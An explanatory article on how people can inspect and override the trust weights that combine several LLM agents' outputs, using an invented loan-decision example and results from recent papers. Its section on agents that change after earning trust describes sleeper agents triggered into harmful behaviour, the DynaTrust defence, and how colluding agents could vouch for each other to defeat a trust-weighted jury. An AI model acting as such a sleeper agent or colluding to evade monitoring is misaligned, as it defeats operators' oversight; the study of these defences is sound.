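# Human inspection and override of the weights that combine AI agents

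## What are aggregation weights, and what can a person do with them?

Some AI systems reach a decision by combining the outputs of several agents. An agent here is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that has its own instructions and tools and produces its own answer or judgement. Aggregation is the step that turns those answers into one decision. An aggregation weight, or trust weight, is a number that sets how much one agent's answer counts in that step. A person can set the weights by hand, or an algorithm can set them from data or feedback, in which case they are called learned weights.

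Weights appeal to people who have to supervise such a system because there are usually few of them, anyone can read a number, and the operator (the person who runs the system) can change one in seconds. It is less clear whether this amounts to control over the decisions.

### Why combine agents

One reason to combine agents is that their mistakes can cancel. Suppose three agents each judge 80% of cases correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. Weights matter when the agents differ in quality. If one agent is right 95% of the time and two others only 60%, an equal vote is right about 82% of the time, which is worse than using the best agent alone. Giving that agent more weight than the other two combined brings accuracy back to 95%, because its judgment then decides every vote.

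The other reason is division of labour. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system for credit assessment in which separate agents examine an applicant's credit history, income and debts, while another looks for reasons to lend. A later stage balances risk against reward, partly by weighted scoring, before the system approves or refuses the application. On 200 test applications, the best team of agents classified 60% correctly, compared with at most 45.5% for a single agent doing all the subtasks. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the best team did only about ten points better than chance, and the single agents did worse than chance.

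Combining agents often isn't worth it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams across 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budget constant. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent, on financial analysis that splits into separate parts, to 70% worse, on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Voting corrects errors on self-contained questions, but errors accumulate over a long chain of actions. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks, and single agents keep improving. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites further studies in which one agent did at least as well as several with the same computing budget.

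Only a minority of systems use trust weights so far. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations had many agents by mid-2026 but rarely connected them deliberately. Banks already let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), but a program that drafts a memo does not combine weighted votes from several agents.

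### Where the weights sit

Weights are simplest in a vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a scheme that weights each agent's vote by the confidence it reports. Correcting for the models' tendency to be overconfident worked slightly better than using the raw confidence or ignoring it. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses track records, one of several ways to learn a weight. An agent's trust score is its number of correct answers divided by its total answers. Each subject has a separate score, so an agent with a good record in coding still starts at a neutral 0.5 in medicine. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a hub agent reads its peers' reports and an equation weights them. When code or an equation applies the weights, the same answers and weights should produce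 the same decision every time, and a person can check it with a calculator.

Weights can also be attached to the links, or edges, of a communication graph, a map of which agents pass messages to which. Each weight can be positive for support or negative for opposition. In *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling*, He, He and colleagues (2026) put signs on the links between answers. An AI assessor compares the answers in pairs and records a positive number for support, a negative one for contradiction and zero where it cannot tell. A minus sign there marks a clash between two answers to one question, and they warn that it does not identify an unreliable agent. The number of edge weights grows quickly as agents are added. If every agent has a weight for every other agent, three agents need six weights and twenty need 380.

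Some weights are not used in any formula. The system in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) adds text to each agent's instructions, with trust weights from 0.0 to 1.0 and an order to "Follow the consensus of the HIGHEST-TRUST agents, not democratic majority." These weights are advice in a prompt, and only measurement can show how far the language model acts on them.

Some systems have no trust weight that an operator can read or edit, because the weighing happens inside the model. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), for example, models use past interactions to work out which of their peers is the most reliable. On a hard multiple-choice exam, most of the models pick the right peer more than 90% of the time.

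AI researchers also use "weights" to mean the parameters inside a neural network, which can cause confusion. Llama3-70B, one of the models that Jajoo and colleagues tried, has about 70 billion of them. A loan officer can't interpret any single parameter, and changing a model's behaviour through its parameters normally takes retraining. A trust weight is outside the models. In a plain vote, changing it affects only how the agents' answers are counted.

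### A refused loan

Take an invented lender with three agents. The credit-history agent has a weight of 0.6, the income agent 0.25 and the debt agent 0.15. An application comes in. The credit-history agent returns "refuse" and the other two return "approve". Count an approval as +1 and a refusal as −1, multiply each by its weight and add:

−0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15 = −0.2

The total is negative, so the system refuses the loan, although two agents out of three favoured it. Now the operator cuts the credit-history weight to 0.3:

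−0.3 + 0.25 + 0.15 = +0.1

The same three answers now produce an approval. The tipping point is 0.4, the combined weight of the other two agents. (The new weights add up to 0.7 and no longer to 1. Dividing each by 0.7 would restore the sum and leave the result alone.)

An operator who dislikes the refusal can do four different things about it, and they are easy to run together.

| Operation | What the operator does | This application | Later applications |
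|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reads the weights and the record of how the system used them | Still refused | No change |
| Adjustment | Sets the credit-history weight to 0.3 and lets the system go on learning | Approved, if the system decides it again | Start from 0.3, which later learning may raise or lower |
| Weight override | Imposes 0.3 and bars the system from changing it | Approved, if the system decides it again | Stay at 0.3 until a person lifts the override |
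| Decision override | Approves the loan by hand | Approved | Weights stay at 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 |

Lowering the credit-history agent's weight to 0.3 means it can no longer block any loan that the other two agents favour, even one to an applicant with a string of defaults. Overriding a single decision avoids this side effect, but the system can still make the same mistake again. The right choice depends on whether the agent's weight is too high in general or the agent was wrong only in this case, and a single refused loan is very weak evidence that the weight is too high.

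Decision override is the familiar kind of control. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in these systems, describes human oversight as letting people review, edit or approve what agents produce, often with a confirmation step before anything risky or irreversible. *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk system, similarly starts from the principle that an agent should not be an unrestricted decision maker and that its output should go to a human reviewer. Some people also want inspection. Some of the builders interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) understood transparency as audit logs and step-by-step traces, others as visual displays of how the agents interact. Auditors can usually only inspect, because they examine a decision afterwards and have no power to change it.

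### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk, to know which interventions exist and to foresee what they would do.
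- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which takes attention as well as freedom.
- Fitting intentions: the person actually wants to reduce the risk.

How effective human oversight must be depends on the setting. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's rules are poorly suited to autonomous agents.

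Access to the weights could help give a person causal power. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting parameters as one form of oversight, so a working control over trust weights qualifies in principle. Inspection alone does not qualify, because they hold that a "mere observer" can only watch the harm happen. They also exclude "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something, such as a malfunctioning stop button.

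The weights give the operator only partial epistemic access. From the three weights, the operator can tell that the credit-history agent decided the case, but not why it returned "refuse", whether it was right, or how a weight of 0.3 would affect the next thousand applicants. Epistemic access requires that last kind of knowledge, and to get it the operator would also need the agents' reasons and track records.

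Access to the weights does not give an overseer self-control or fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating job may make good intentions more likely, but that depends on how an employer designs the work. Control over weights may even let bad intentions do more harm. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who overwrites the rankings of people of colour. That overseer has to change each ranking separately, whereas one with access to the weights could make a single change, giving more weight to whichever agent ranks those applicants low.

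People may not need control over the weights at all. For an AI tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can override decisions by disregarding the output, and can report problems to the provider. Weight control has to offer something more, and the best candidate is scale. Reid and colleagues describe how agents outpace their reviewers until the reviewers approve by reflex. Changing one weight can correct ten thousand loan decisions that nobody could correct by hand, though a bad change would affect all of them too.

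### Grounds for hope and for doubt

The case for this kind of oversight is that the weights are a small set of readable numbers, which a person can change without retraining anything and change back if the result is bad. Designers make a similar case for tracing decisions. *PAMAS* (2026), a system for detecting misinformation, arranges its agents in a hierarchy meant to let a human auditor follow a judgement down through the layers and see which agent contributed to it and why. The designers argue this from the system's structure, and a test with real auditors would be needed to show that they find the right agent.

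The most basic doubt concerns correlated errors, which are mistakes that agents tend to make on the same cases. The 90% accuracy of the three-agent vote depended on independent mistakes. If all three agents fail on the same fifth of the cases, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than one agent, and no set of weights will help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how far real models are from independence. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and greater for more accurate models even when they came from different companies. An operator who picks the most accurate agents available will therefore tend to pick ones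 that make the same mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Putting all the weight on the best model would have beaten the vote, provided someone knew beforehand which model that was.

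In the lender example, suppose the income agent and the debt agent run on the same underlying model, and both overlook that the applicant's job ends in March. Their two approvals are then one mistake counted twice. Because the operator cut the credit-history weight to 0.3, that mistake now determines the decision. The operator could not have seen this risk from the weights 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15.

The weights may also have no effect on the result. In *POIROT* (2026), the agents in a failed system vote on which of them caused the failure, and a formula gives some votes more weight than others. Replacing those weights with equal ones changed no combined result for any benchmark, model or condition tested, because the formula varied the weights so little that they could have reversed only a near tie. If an operator could adjust the weights only within that narrow range, they would be a pseudo-option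 in the sense that Sterz and colleagues describe, even though the operator could read them easily.

Even when a weight works, an override helps only if the operator chooses a better value than the algorithm did. Few studies directly examine people overriding agent weights, and the nearest findings are about how oversight feels. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, when they had no meaningful choice. These findings don't show whether an operator who could freely set the credit-history weight would make better or worse loans.

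## How does a system learn how much to trust each agent?

An operator needs to know how the algorithm calculated a learned weight before replacing it, because the same number can mean different things. Suppose the lender's screen shows 0.8 next to the credit-history agent.

| Where the weight comes from | What the system needs | What 0.8 means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test cases, turned into log-odds | Cases with known answers | The agent is right about 69% of the time on yes-or-no questions |
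| A running score | A mark for the agent after each case | Its recent marks average about 0.8 |
| Multiplicative weights, scaled to add up to 1 | A loss for every agent after each case | It has lost less than the others; how much less depends on a setting |
| Learned links | A score for the whole team's result | The link is present in about 80% of trial runs |
| Agreement among the agents | Many cases, no known answers | It is right about 80% of the time, or about 20% |

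### Accuracy on known answers

The most direct method is to test the agents on cases with known answers. A short derivation then turns the results into weights.

Suppose every question has K possible answers, and agent i picks the right one with probability p_i. Assume that all K answers are equally likely beforehand, that an agent in error is equally likely to pick any of the K − 1 wrong ones, and that the agents err independently. Shuffling the order of the options ensures the first two conditions, but not independence. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under all these assumptions, no way of combining the answers is right more often than a weighted vote with the correct weights.

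To find those weights, take one candidate answer, s, and work out how probable the agents' votes would be if s were correct. An agent that voted for s contributes a factor of p_i. An agent that voted for something else made one particular mistake out of K − 1, so it contributes (1 − p_i)/(K − 1). Because the agents are independent, the factors multiply. Now compare the product with a baseline in which every agent contributes the factor for a mistake. Each vote for s multiplies that baseline by

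(K − 1)p_i / (1 − p_i)

The baseline is the same for every candidate, so only these multipliers matter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the best answer is the one whose supporters have the largest total weight, where

w_i = ln[(K − 1)p_i / (1 − p_i)]

With two options, this weight is the log-odds that the agent is right. An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, 0.6 gives 0.41, random guessing gives zero and 0.4 gives −0.41. The last weight is negative because when an agent is wrong 60% of the time, its recommendation is evidence for the other option. Correlated errors can also give a negative weight to an agent that beats chance. The sign also depends on the number of options. An agent that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions is well above the chance rate of 25%, so its weight is positive, at +0.69.

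Log-odds spread the agents further apart than raw accuracies do. The earlier team had one agent at 95% and two at 60%. If the system uses those accuracies directly as weights, the two weaker agents total 1.20 against 0.95 and can outvote the strong one. With log-odds they total 0.81 against 2.94, so the strong agent decides every case. Eight 60% agents would have to vote the same way to outvote it. Ai and colleagues show that the weighted vote strictly beats each individual agent unless one agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' together.

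Scaling the weights to add up to 1 changes no decision, but it hides how accurate the agents are. The lender's weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 fit accuracies of 84%, 66% and 60%, but also 97%, 80% and 70%, so an operator who sees only the scaled weights can't tell a good team of agents from a mediocre one.

Agents often fail together simply because some questions are hard. Their errors are then not independent, but a weighted vote can still be optimal. Ai and colleagues give the example of two agents that flip coins on 30% of the questions and are always right on the rest. Each is right 85% of the time, and both are right 77.5% of the time, whereas independence would predict 72%. In their model, a hard question shrinks every agent's weight in the same proportion, which leaves the winning answer unchanged. The right weight is then the agent's underlying ability rather than the log-odds of its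 overall accuracy. This result does not cover agents that share a particular blind spot.

Ai and colleagues simulated four independent agents with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 10,000 questions. With two options per question, an equal vote was right 85.1% of the time, the best agent alone 90.3%, and a vote with ideal weights 91.4%. Ideal weights therefore gained only about one percentage point over the best agent, even though the agents' errors were uncorrelated and their accuracies were known exactly. With ten options, the equal vote already reached 95.5%, compared with 96.8% for ideal weights, because agents that err independently rarely choose the same wrong answer out of nine.

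In practice, an operator has to estimate each agent's accuracy, and small tests give imprecise estimates. If an agent gets 90 of 100 test cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, and its weight anywhere from 1.6 to 2.8. For an agent that gets 60 right, the plausible weights run from about zero to 0.8. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that when language models act as judges and labelled cases are few, those cases are usually better used to learn how to correct every judge's scores than to pick a smaller panel by accuracy.

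A lender may wait years to find out whether an approved applicant repays, and it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have. Repayment records therefore make it much easier to detect an agent that approves too freely than one that refuses too freely.

### Running scores

A one-off test produces a fixed weight. Many systems instead update an agent's trust after every case, often with a moving average:

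T_new = aT + (1 − a)z

Here T is the old score, z is a mark between 0 and 1 for the latest case, and a is the fraction of the old score that is kept. With a = 0.9, an agent at 0.80 that makes a mistake drops to 0.72, and a correct answer then lifts it to 0.75. At this value of a, each mark's effect on the score halves after about seven further cases. The same updating can later undo an operator's adjustment.

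If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score fluctuates quite widely around the agent's recent accuracy. For an agent with a steady accuracy of 80%, the typical deviation is 0.09 when a = 0.9, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.71 is weak evidence that the agent's accuracy has changed. Setting a to 0.99 cuts the typical deviation to 0.03, but the score then takes about ten times as long to reflect a real change.

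A lot depends on where z comes from. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, describe agents that discuss a question for up to three rounds, each hearing from only a few others. Their mark has two ingredients:

z = ρV + (1 − ρ)A

V is a score from a verifier, which may be a program that checks the arithmetic or, when no program can do the check, another language model. A measures how much the agent agrees with the majority, and ρ sets the relative weight of V and A.

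Suppose the majority is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the verifier is perfect. An agent that is always right averages 1 from the verifier and 0.8 for agreeing with the majority. An agent that copies the majority averages 0.8 from the verifier and 1 for agreement. With an equal mix, both agents' scores settle around 0.9, so the system trusts them equally. If agreement counts for more than half of the score, the copier scores higher than the agent that is always right, and at ρ = 0 the score measures only agreement with the majority. Gou and Liu do not give the mix they used, so it is hard to say what their trust scores measure.

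Trust also reinforces itself, because more trusted agents have more influence on the consensus, and agreeing with the consensus raises the system's trust in an agent. Gou and Liu warn that an agent with a lucky start can come to dominate, and they suggest occasionally consulting less trusted agents.

The trust weights seemed to help in tests. Six agents, all running on the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered 300 maths word problems, and removing the weights lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 81.5%, a difference of about eight problems. No test isolated the effect of the majority term. The algorithm also starts every question from equal trust, so the scores reflect at most three rounds of one discussion rather than a record built up across questions.

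Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, are an older alternative with a mathematical guarantee. All agents start with the same weight. After each case, the system multiplies an agent's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and η is the learning rate. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, use this kind of rule to weight five aspects of trust, such as factual reliability and keeping to an assigned role, but it works the same way for agents. Over T cases with N agents, a system that follows one agent at random, in proportion to the weights, makes on average at most

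√((T/2) ln N)

more mistakes than the best single agent. For three agents and 1,000 loan applications that is about 23 extra mistakes. The guarantee needs no independence between the agents, but the benchmark is the best agent and not the best possible combination.

An operator could easily misread the resulting weights and conclude that an agent with 80% accuracy is worthless. In the lender's case, each mistake cuts an agent's weight by about 9% at the learning rate required for the guarantee. After 1,000 applications, the agent with 80% accuracy will have made about 100 more mistakes than one with 90%, and its weight will be less than a ten-thousandth of the other's. The log-odds formula would give the same two agents weights of 1.39 and 2.20.

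### Connections learned from the team's results

Keeping running scores requires grading each agent separately, whereas *GPTSwarm* (2024), an early framework for optimising teams of language models, needs only a score for the team's final result. It represents the team as a graph whose nodes are calls to models or tools and whose edges carry information between them. Each possible edge between agents has a probability of being present.

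The system draws a graph at random from those probabilities, runs it on some tasks and scores the outcome. It then adjusts the probabilities with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes the links of successful graphs more likely to be drawn again. Trying every graph is impractical because 20 possible links already allow more than a million combinations.

According to the package page for GPTSwarm, the optimisation moves each link's value towards 0, which cuts the link, or 1, which creates it. A learned value of 0.95 therefore means that the link is almost certain to be kept, not that the agent at the other end is right 95% of the time.

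A system can learn these weights from very little data. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) ran GPTSwarm for comparison with a training budget of 40 to 80 queries, a starting probability of 0.10 per link and 20 sampled graphs in each round. Each link therefore appears in only about two of the 20 graphs at the start, and chance results in those two can push its probability up or down.

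*Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that learning the weights did more to thin out a fully connected team, which saves computation, than to raise accuracy. Learning may also protect against sabotage. *The Society of HiveMind* (2025) repeated a test from the GPTSwarm work in which some agents answer maliciously. The performance of most unoptimised teams fell by 10–15%, while optimised teams stayed stable.

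Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* that useless but harmless agents are harder to weed out than harmful ones. They built teams with two agents that answered the question, two that copied existing answers and two that wrote irrelevant text. All six could feed into a final decision-maker. They then trained the links on task success, using GPTSwarm's method. With Llama-3-70B, the link weights into the final agent added up to 1.29 for the two agents that answered the question and 1.08 for the two that wrote irrelevant text. The team still got 72.0% of the questions right.

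Presumably the final agent mostly ignored the irrelevant text. Links that didn't reduce accuracy didn't lower the score either, so nothing weakened them. Chen and colleagues then added signals from inside the models, which estimate how much an agent relies on the text it receives and how much on what it memorised in training. The irrelevant agents' total fell to 0.20 and the team of agents used about a third less text, with accuracy almost unchanged at 71.2%. A company that rents its models through an online interface can't use these signals because it has no access to the models' internal states.

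Scoring only the final result also rewards bad routes that happen to reach the right answer. Chen and colleagues note that learning can then reinforce a bad route and make the system less likely to try the good one.

### Models that judge their peers

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, models work out which peers to trust by reading a record of earlier questions and each peer's answers. The record doesn't include the correct answers, so each model has to judge for itself which peers did well.

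Giving a model a record of its peers' past performance does not ensure that the model uses it. Researchers trained small models alongside two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and gave the models five past rounds to read. In the test, they swapped the peers' behaviour, so a model that relied on the record should have followed the wrong peer and done badly. When the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths problems, and on coding problems it rose from 86.5% to 89.2%. It had learned to judge the peers' current answers and hardly used the history. Its own judgment was not strong either, since its maths accuracy dropped to 48.7% when both peers were wrong.

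*Epistemic Context Learning* splits the task into two steps. The model first sees only its peers' record and writes a profile of them that ends by naming the most reliable one. It then receives the profile, the new question and the new answers, without the record. During training, it is rewarded separately for naming the right peer and for giving the right final answer. Qwen 2.5-3B reached 100% on both the maths and the coding tests when the peers showed their reasoning. One peer was always right, which makes this result less surprising.

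When the researchers combined the stages but still rewarded the model for naming the reliable peer, maths accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in the version where peers showed only their answers. The model had learned to earn the reward by using shortcuts in the current answers instead of studying the past.

Larger models used the two-stage method without extra training, in teams where one of four peers was always strong. When the other three gave deliberately flawed answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% without the history and 97.8% with it on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 90% to 100%. The MMLU-Pro test had only 90 questions and the GPQA test only 40, so the GPQA gain amounts to four answers. With ordinary peers, the benefit was smaller and sometimes absent, and Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower on MMLU-Pro with the history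 (85.6%) than without it (87.8%).

The profile may show an operator why the model trusts a peer, which a score like 0.8 cannot do, but it contains no number for the operator to adjust.

### Learning without known answers

Often nobody knows the right answers, and the system has only the agents' votes. The standard method for this case goes back to the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who published it in 1979. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it for language models. Each agent has an error table, or confusion matrix, which lists how often it gives each answer for each true answer. Starting from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

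1. Use the current error tables to estimate how probable each answer is in every case.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the error tables.

It stops when the estimates settle.

It may seem odd that votes alone can reveal accuracy, but with two options the arithmetic is simple. Write c = 2p − 1 for an agent's margin over chance, so that accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 become margins of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.2. Call the agents A, B and C. If two agents err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their margins. A and B agree on 58% of cases, A and C on 42%, and B and C on 48%, so the products are 0.16, −0.16 and −0.04. Anyone can compute these from the votes. Then

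c_A² = (0.16 × −0.16) / −0.04 = 0.64

which makes A's margin 0.8 or −0.8. Agent A is right 90% of the time, or 10% of the time.

Nothing in the votes can decide between the two. Suppose half of all applications deserve approval, and consider the pattern in which A and B approve and C refuses. Its probability is

½(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) + ½(0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.17

where the first term covers applications that deserve approval and the second those that don't. Now reverse every accuracy, to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and reverse every true label as well:

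½(0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4) + ½(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.17

The terms have swapped places, so the total is the same. This holds for every pattern of votes, even when the split is uneven, with 70% of applications deserving approval in the original version and 30% in the reversed one. Even a million more votes would not help to tell the two versions apart. Yet in the reversed version the weights 2.20, 0.41 and −0.41 become −2.20, −0.41 and 0.41, and every decision flips.

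Something outside the votes has to determine the signs. Ai and colleagues assume that no agent does worse than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models that act as judges, picks the version that agrees more with the majority vote. Both choices are reasonable for competent models but would fail on a subject where most of the agents share a misconception. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) has a firmer basis, because it starts the algorithm from 400 human-labelled examples and a built-in assumption that the two models are more often right than wrong.

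Choosing only the sign would take far fewer labels. In the example, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time under one version and 10% under the other. Testing both versions on five cases with known answers and keeping the one that gets more right would leave a less than 1% chance of picking the wrong version. A lender that can establish the truth for even a few applications has little excuse for relying on the assumption.

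Correlated errors do more damage here than in a test with known answers, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. In the lender example, suppose the income and debt agents are each right only 60% of the time but agree on 95% of applications because they run on the same model. The credit-history agent is right 90% of the time and errs independently of them, so it agrees with each on 58%. The calculation above would estimate accuracy at 97% for the income and debt agents and 58% for the credit-history agent, which is actually the most accurate. In log-odds, the income and debt agents would each get a weight of about 3.6, and the credit-history agent would get about 0.3.

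Ai and colleagues tested such estimates on real data by fitting the accuracies to the observed agreement rates and then applying the log-odds formula. The tasks were predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, answering exam questions, and predicting which mothers would drop out of a telephone health programme. With four strong models, the weighted vote beat an equal vote by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Across 16 teams, it beat the equal vote in 98% of the comparisons. On the exam questions, the best single model still scored higher than the weighted vote, at 91.0% against 90.4%, but no one could have identified that model from the votes alone.

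Other results from the same tests suggest that the agents were not independent. When Ai and colleagues added four weaker models from the same families to the team, the accuracy of the weighted vote fell on all three tasks, including from 73.7% to 72.4% on chatbot preferences. If the agents were independent and the weights correct, adding an agent would not lower accuracy on average. On exam questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong answer, the weights raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%, which still left about three-quarters of the answers wrong.

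Another drawback of full error tables is their size. On a five-point scale, each agent's table has 20 free numbers, and the system has to estimate all of them from the votes. *AGORA* (2026) takes this into account when comparing the Dawid–Skene method with a plain average of the judges' scores. If quality is really a matter of degree, the method is also wrong to divide it into classes, and more data does not guarantee that it will beat the average.

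### Agents that change after earning trust

These rules all assume that an agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour. How badly that assumption can fail depends on how quickly the rule discounts old evidence. Suppose an agent gets 950 of its first 1,000 cases right and then gets every case wrong. If the system measures trust as the agent's share of correct answers, trust falls to 0.5 only after 900 more mistakes. A moving average with a = 0.99 falls to 0.5 after about 64 mistakes, and one with a = 0.9 after seven.

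A system that uses history well is more vulnerable to such a change. *Epistemic Context Learning* repeated the swap of reliable and unreliable peers with its finished method, and Gemini 3 Flash's performance fell by more than 40%. The drop shows that the model was now relying on the peers' records, as intended, and that this reliance hurts performance when a trusted peer becomes unreliable. The paper leaves peers whose reliability shifts over time to future work.

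*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a defence against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. The system checks the instructions that agents send one another and refers doubtful ones to a jury of other agents, whose votes count in proportion to their trust scores and confidence. An agent's trust score is the share of its past actions that were safe, with unsafe actions weighted much more heavily, so it rises slowly and falls fast. When the score drops below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and replaces it with a fresh copy that lacks its memory.

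A score with this kind of penalty is deliberately pessimistic. Nipu and colleagues work out where it settles: if failures count triple, an agent that behaves well 90% of the time ends up at

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75

An operator who took 0.75 for the agent's reliability might raise it, and so remove the caution that the designers built in.

Across four agent frameworks and five language models, DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defence called AgentShield. Without the history, DynaTrust blocked fewer attacks in every combination of framework and model, by roughly 5 to 21 percentage points. Li and colleagues also tried isolating an agent at its first offence, which blocked slightly more attacks (94.8%) but flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks as malicious, compared with 2.2% for DynaTrust. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from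 85.4% to 66.5%, while DynaTrust kept it at 84.9%.

Tolerance can also delay the response to a compromised agent. In a run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, trust in the compromised agent first dropped sharply at turn 7, recovered somewhat, and did not cross the threshold until turn 69. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jury works only if most of its members are honest, so a coordinated group of bad agents could vouch for one another.

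Their test doesn't show whether the replacement copy should have been trusted so quickly. Its trust score reached about 0.95 within three turns, on almost no record of its own. That is sensible if the fault was in the old agent's memory, which the system discards, but the copy would share any fault in the underlying model.

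## What does a plus or minus sign between two agents mean?

In systems that combine agents, a negative learned weight can mean at least four things, though most people would take the minus sign to mean distrust. Two answers may conflict, an agent may be wrong more often than chance, a designer may have told one agent to criticise another, or two agents may tend to make the same mistakes.

An operator who confuses these will make the wrong correction. Suppose the lender's screen shows a minus sign between the debt agent and the credit-history agent. If their answers conflict on this application, someone has to find out which is right, and the weights may not need to change. If the debt agent is worse than chance, it needs repair, and until then the minus sign is useful because it reverses the agent's bad advice. If the debt agent's job is to object, the sign is part of the design. If the two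 agents share errors, the minus sign may be subtracting the shared part, so removing it would make decisions worse.

### Answers that conflict

SIGMA, the system in which He and colleagues put signs on the links between answers, uses the sign for conflict. The first version of their paper, *Conflict-Resilient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (2026), describes four steps:

1. The system scores the available agents on relevance to the question, confidence, and how much their initial answers differ from the others'. It keeps the best few, usually four or five.
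2. It compares the initial answers in pairs and gives each pair a number. The sign records support or conflict, and the size records how strong it is. The numbers form a signed matrix, a table with one row and one column per agent.
3. The agents read one another's answers and revise their own, with prompts meant to reinforce supporting answers and suppress conflicting ones.
4. The system weights each agent by its net support, which is the sum of its row in the matrix, and produces a final answer.

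The last two steps run on text, so the matrix affects the result only as far as the language models follow their prompts.

In the refused loan, the income and debt agents approve and the credit-history agent refuses. If every link has strength 1, the weights in step 4 can be worked out by hand. The credit-history agent conflicts with both of the others, so its net support is −2. The income and debt agents each have one supporter and one opponent, so their net support is 0. SIGMA divides each agent's net support by the sum of the absolute values, here 2, which gives weights of −1 for credit history and 0 for the other two. Taken literally, the negative weight turns the credit-history agent's refusal into a vote for approval, and the system approves the loan.

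The result is the same as a majority vote, though the method is unusual. The credit-history agent would get −1 even if it were right 95% of the time, because the weight measures how many agents agree with it on this application. An operator who read the −1 as a measure of the agent's reliability and cut its weight for later loans would be penalizing it for disagreeing with the majority.

The first version of the paper could lead readers to treat the signs as ratings of agents' reliability. It describes the links as trust and conflict between agents, and presents SIGMA as a way to identify "which agents to trust or challenge". The revised version, *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling*, attaches the signs to responses instead and warns that a negative edge does not identify an unreliable agent. If two answers to a question contradict each other, at least one is wrong,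 but the sign is the same in both directions and cannot show which. A positive edge does not show that the agents are reliable either, since two agents that share a mistake support each other.

The two versions also label the pairs differently. The first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. This method detects contradiction poorly because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so "approve the loan" and "refuse the loan" will usually come out as similar. The revised version uses an AI assessor, which suits the task better.

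SIGMA also borrows a test from balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider developed in the 1940s. The test multiplies the signs of the three links among any three agents. The triad is balanced if the product is positive and imbalanced otherwise. Two plus signs and one minus sign are therefore imbalanced, which is the right result when the signs describe whether answers agree. If the income agent agrees with the debt agent, and the debt agent agrees with the credit-history agent, then the income and credit-history agents cannot contradict each other, so a minus sign between them means at least one of the three labels is wrong.

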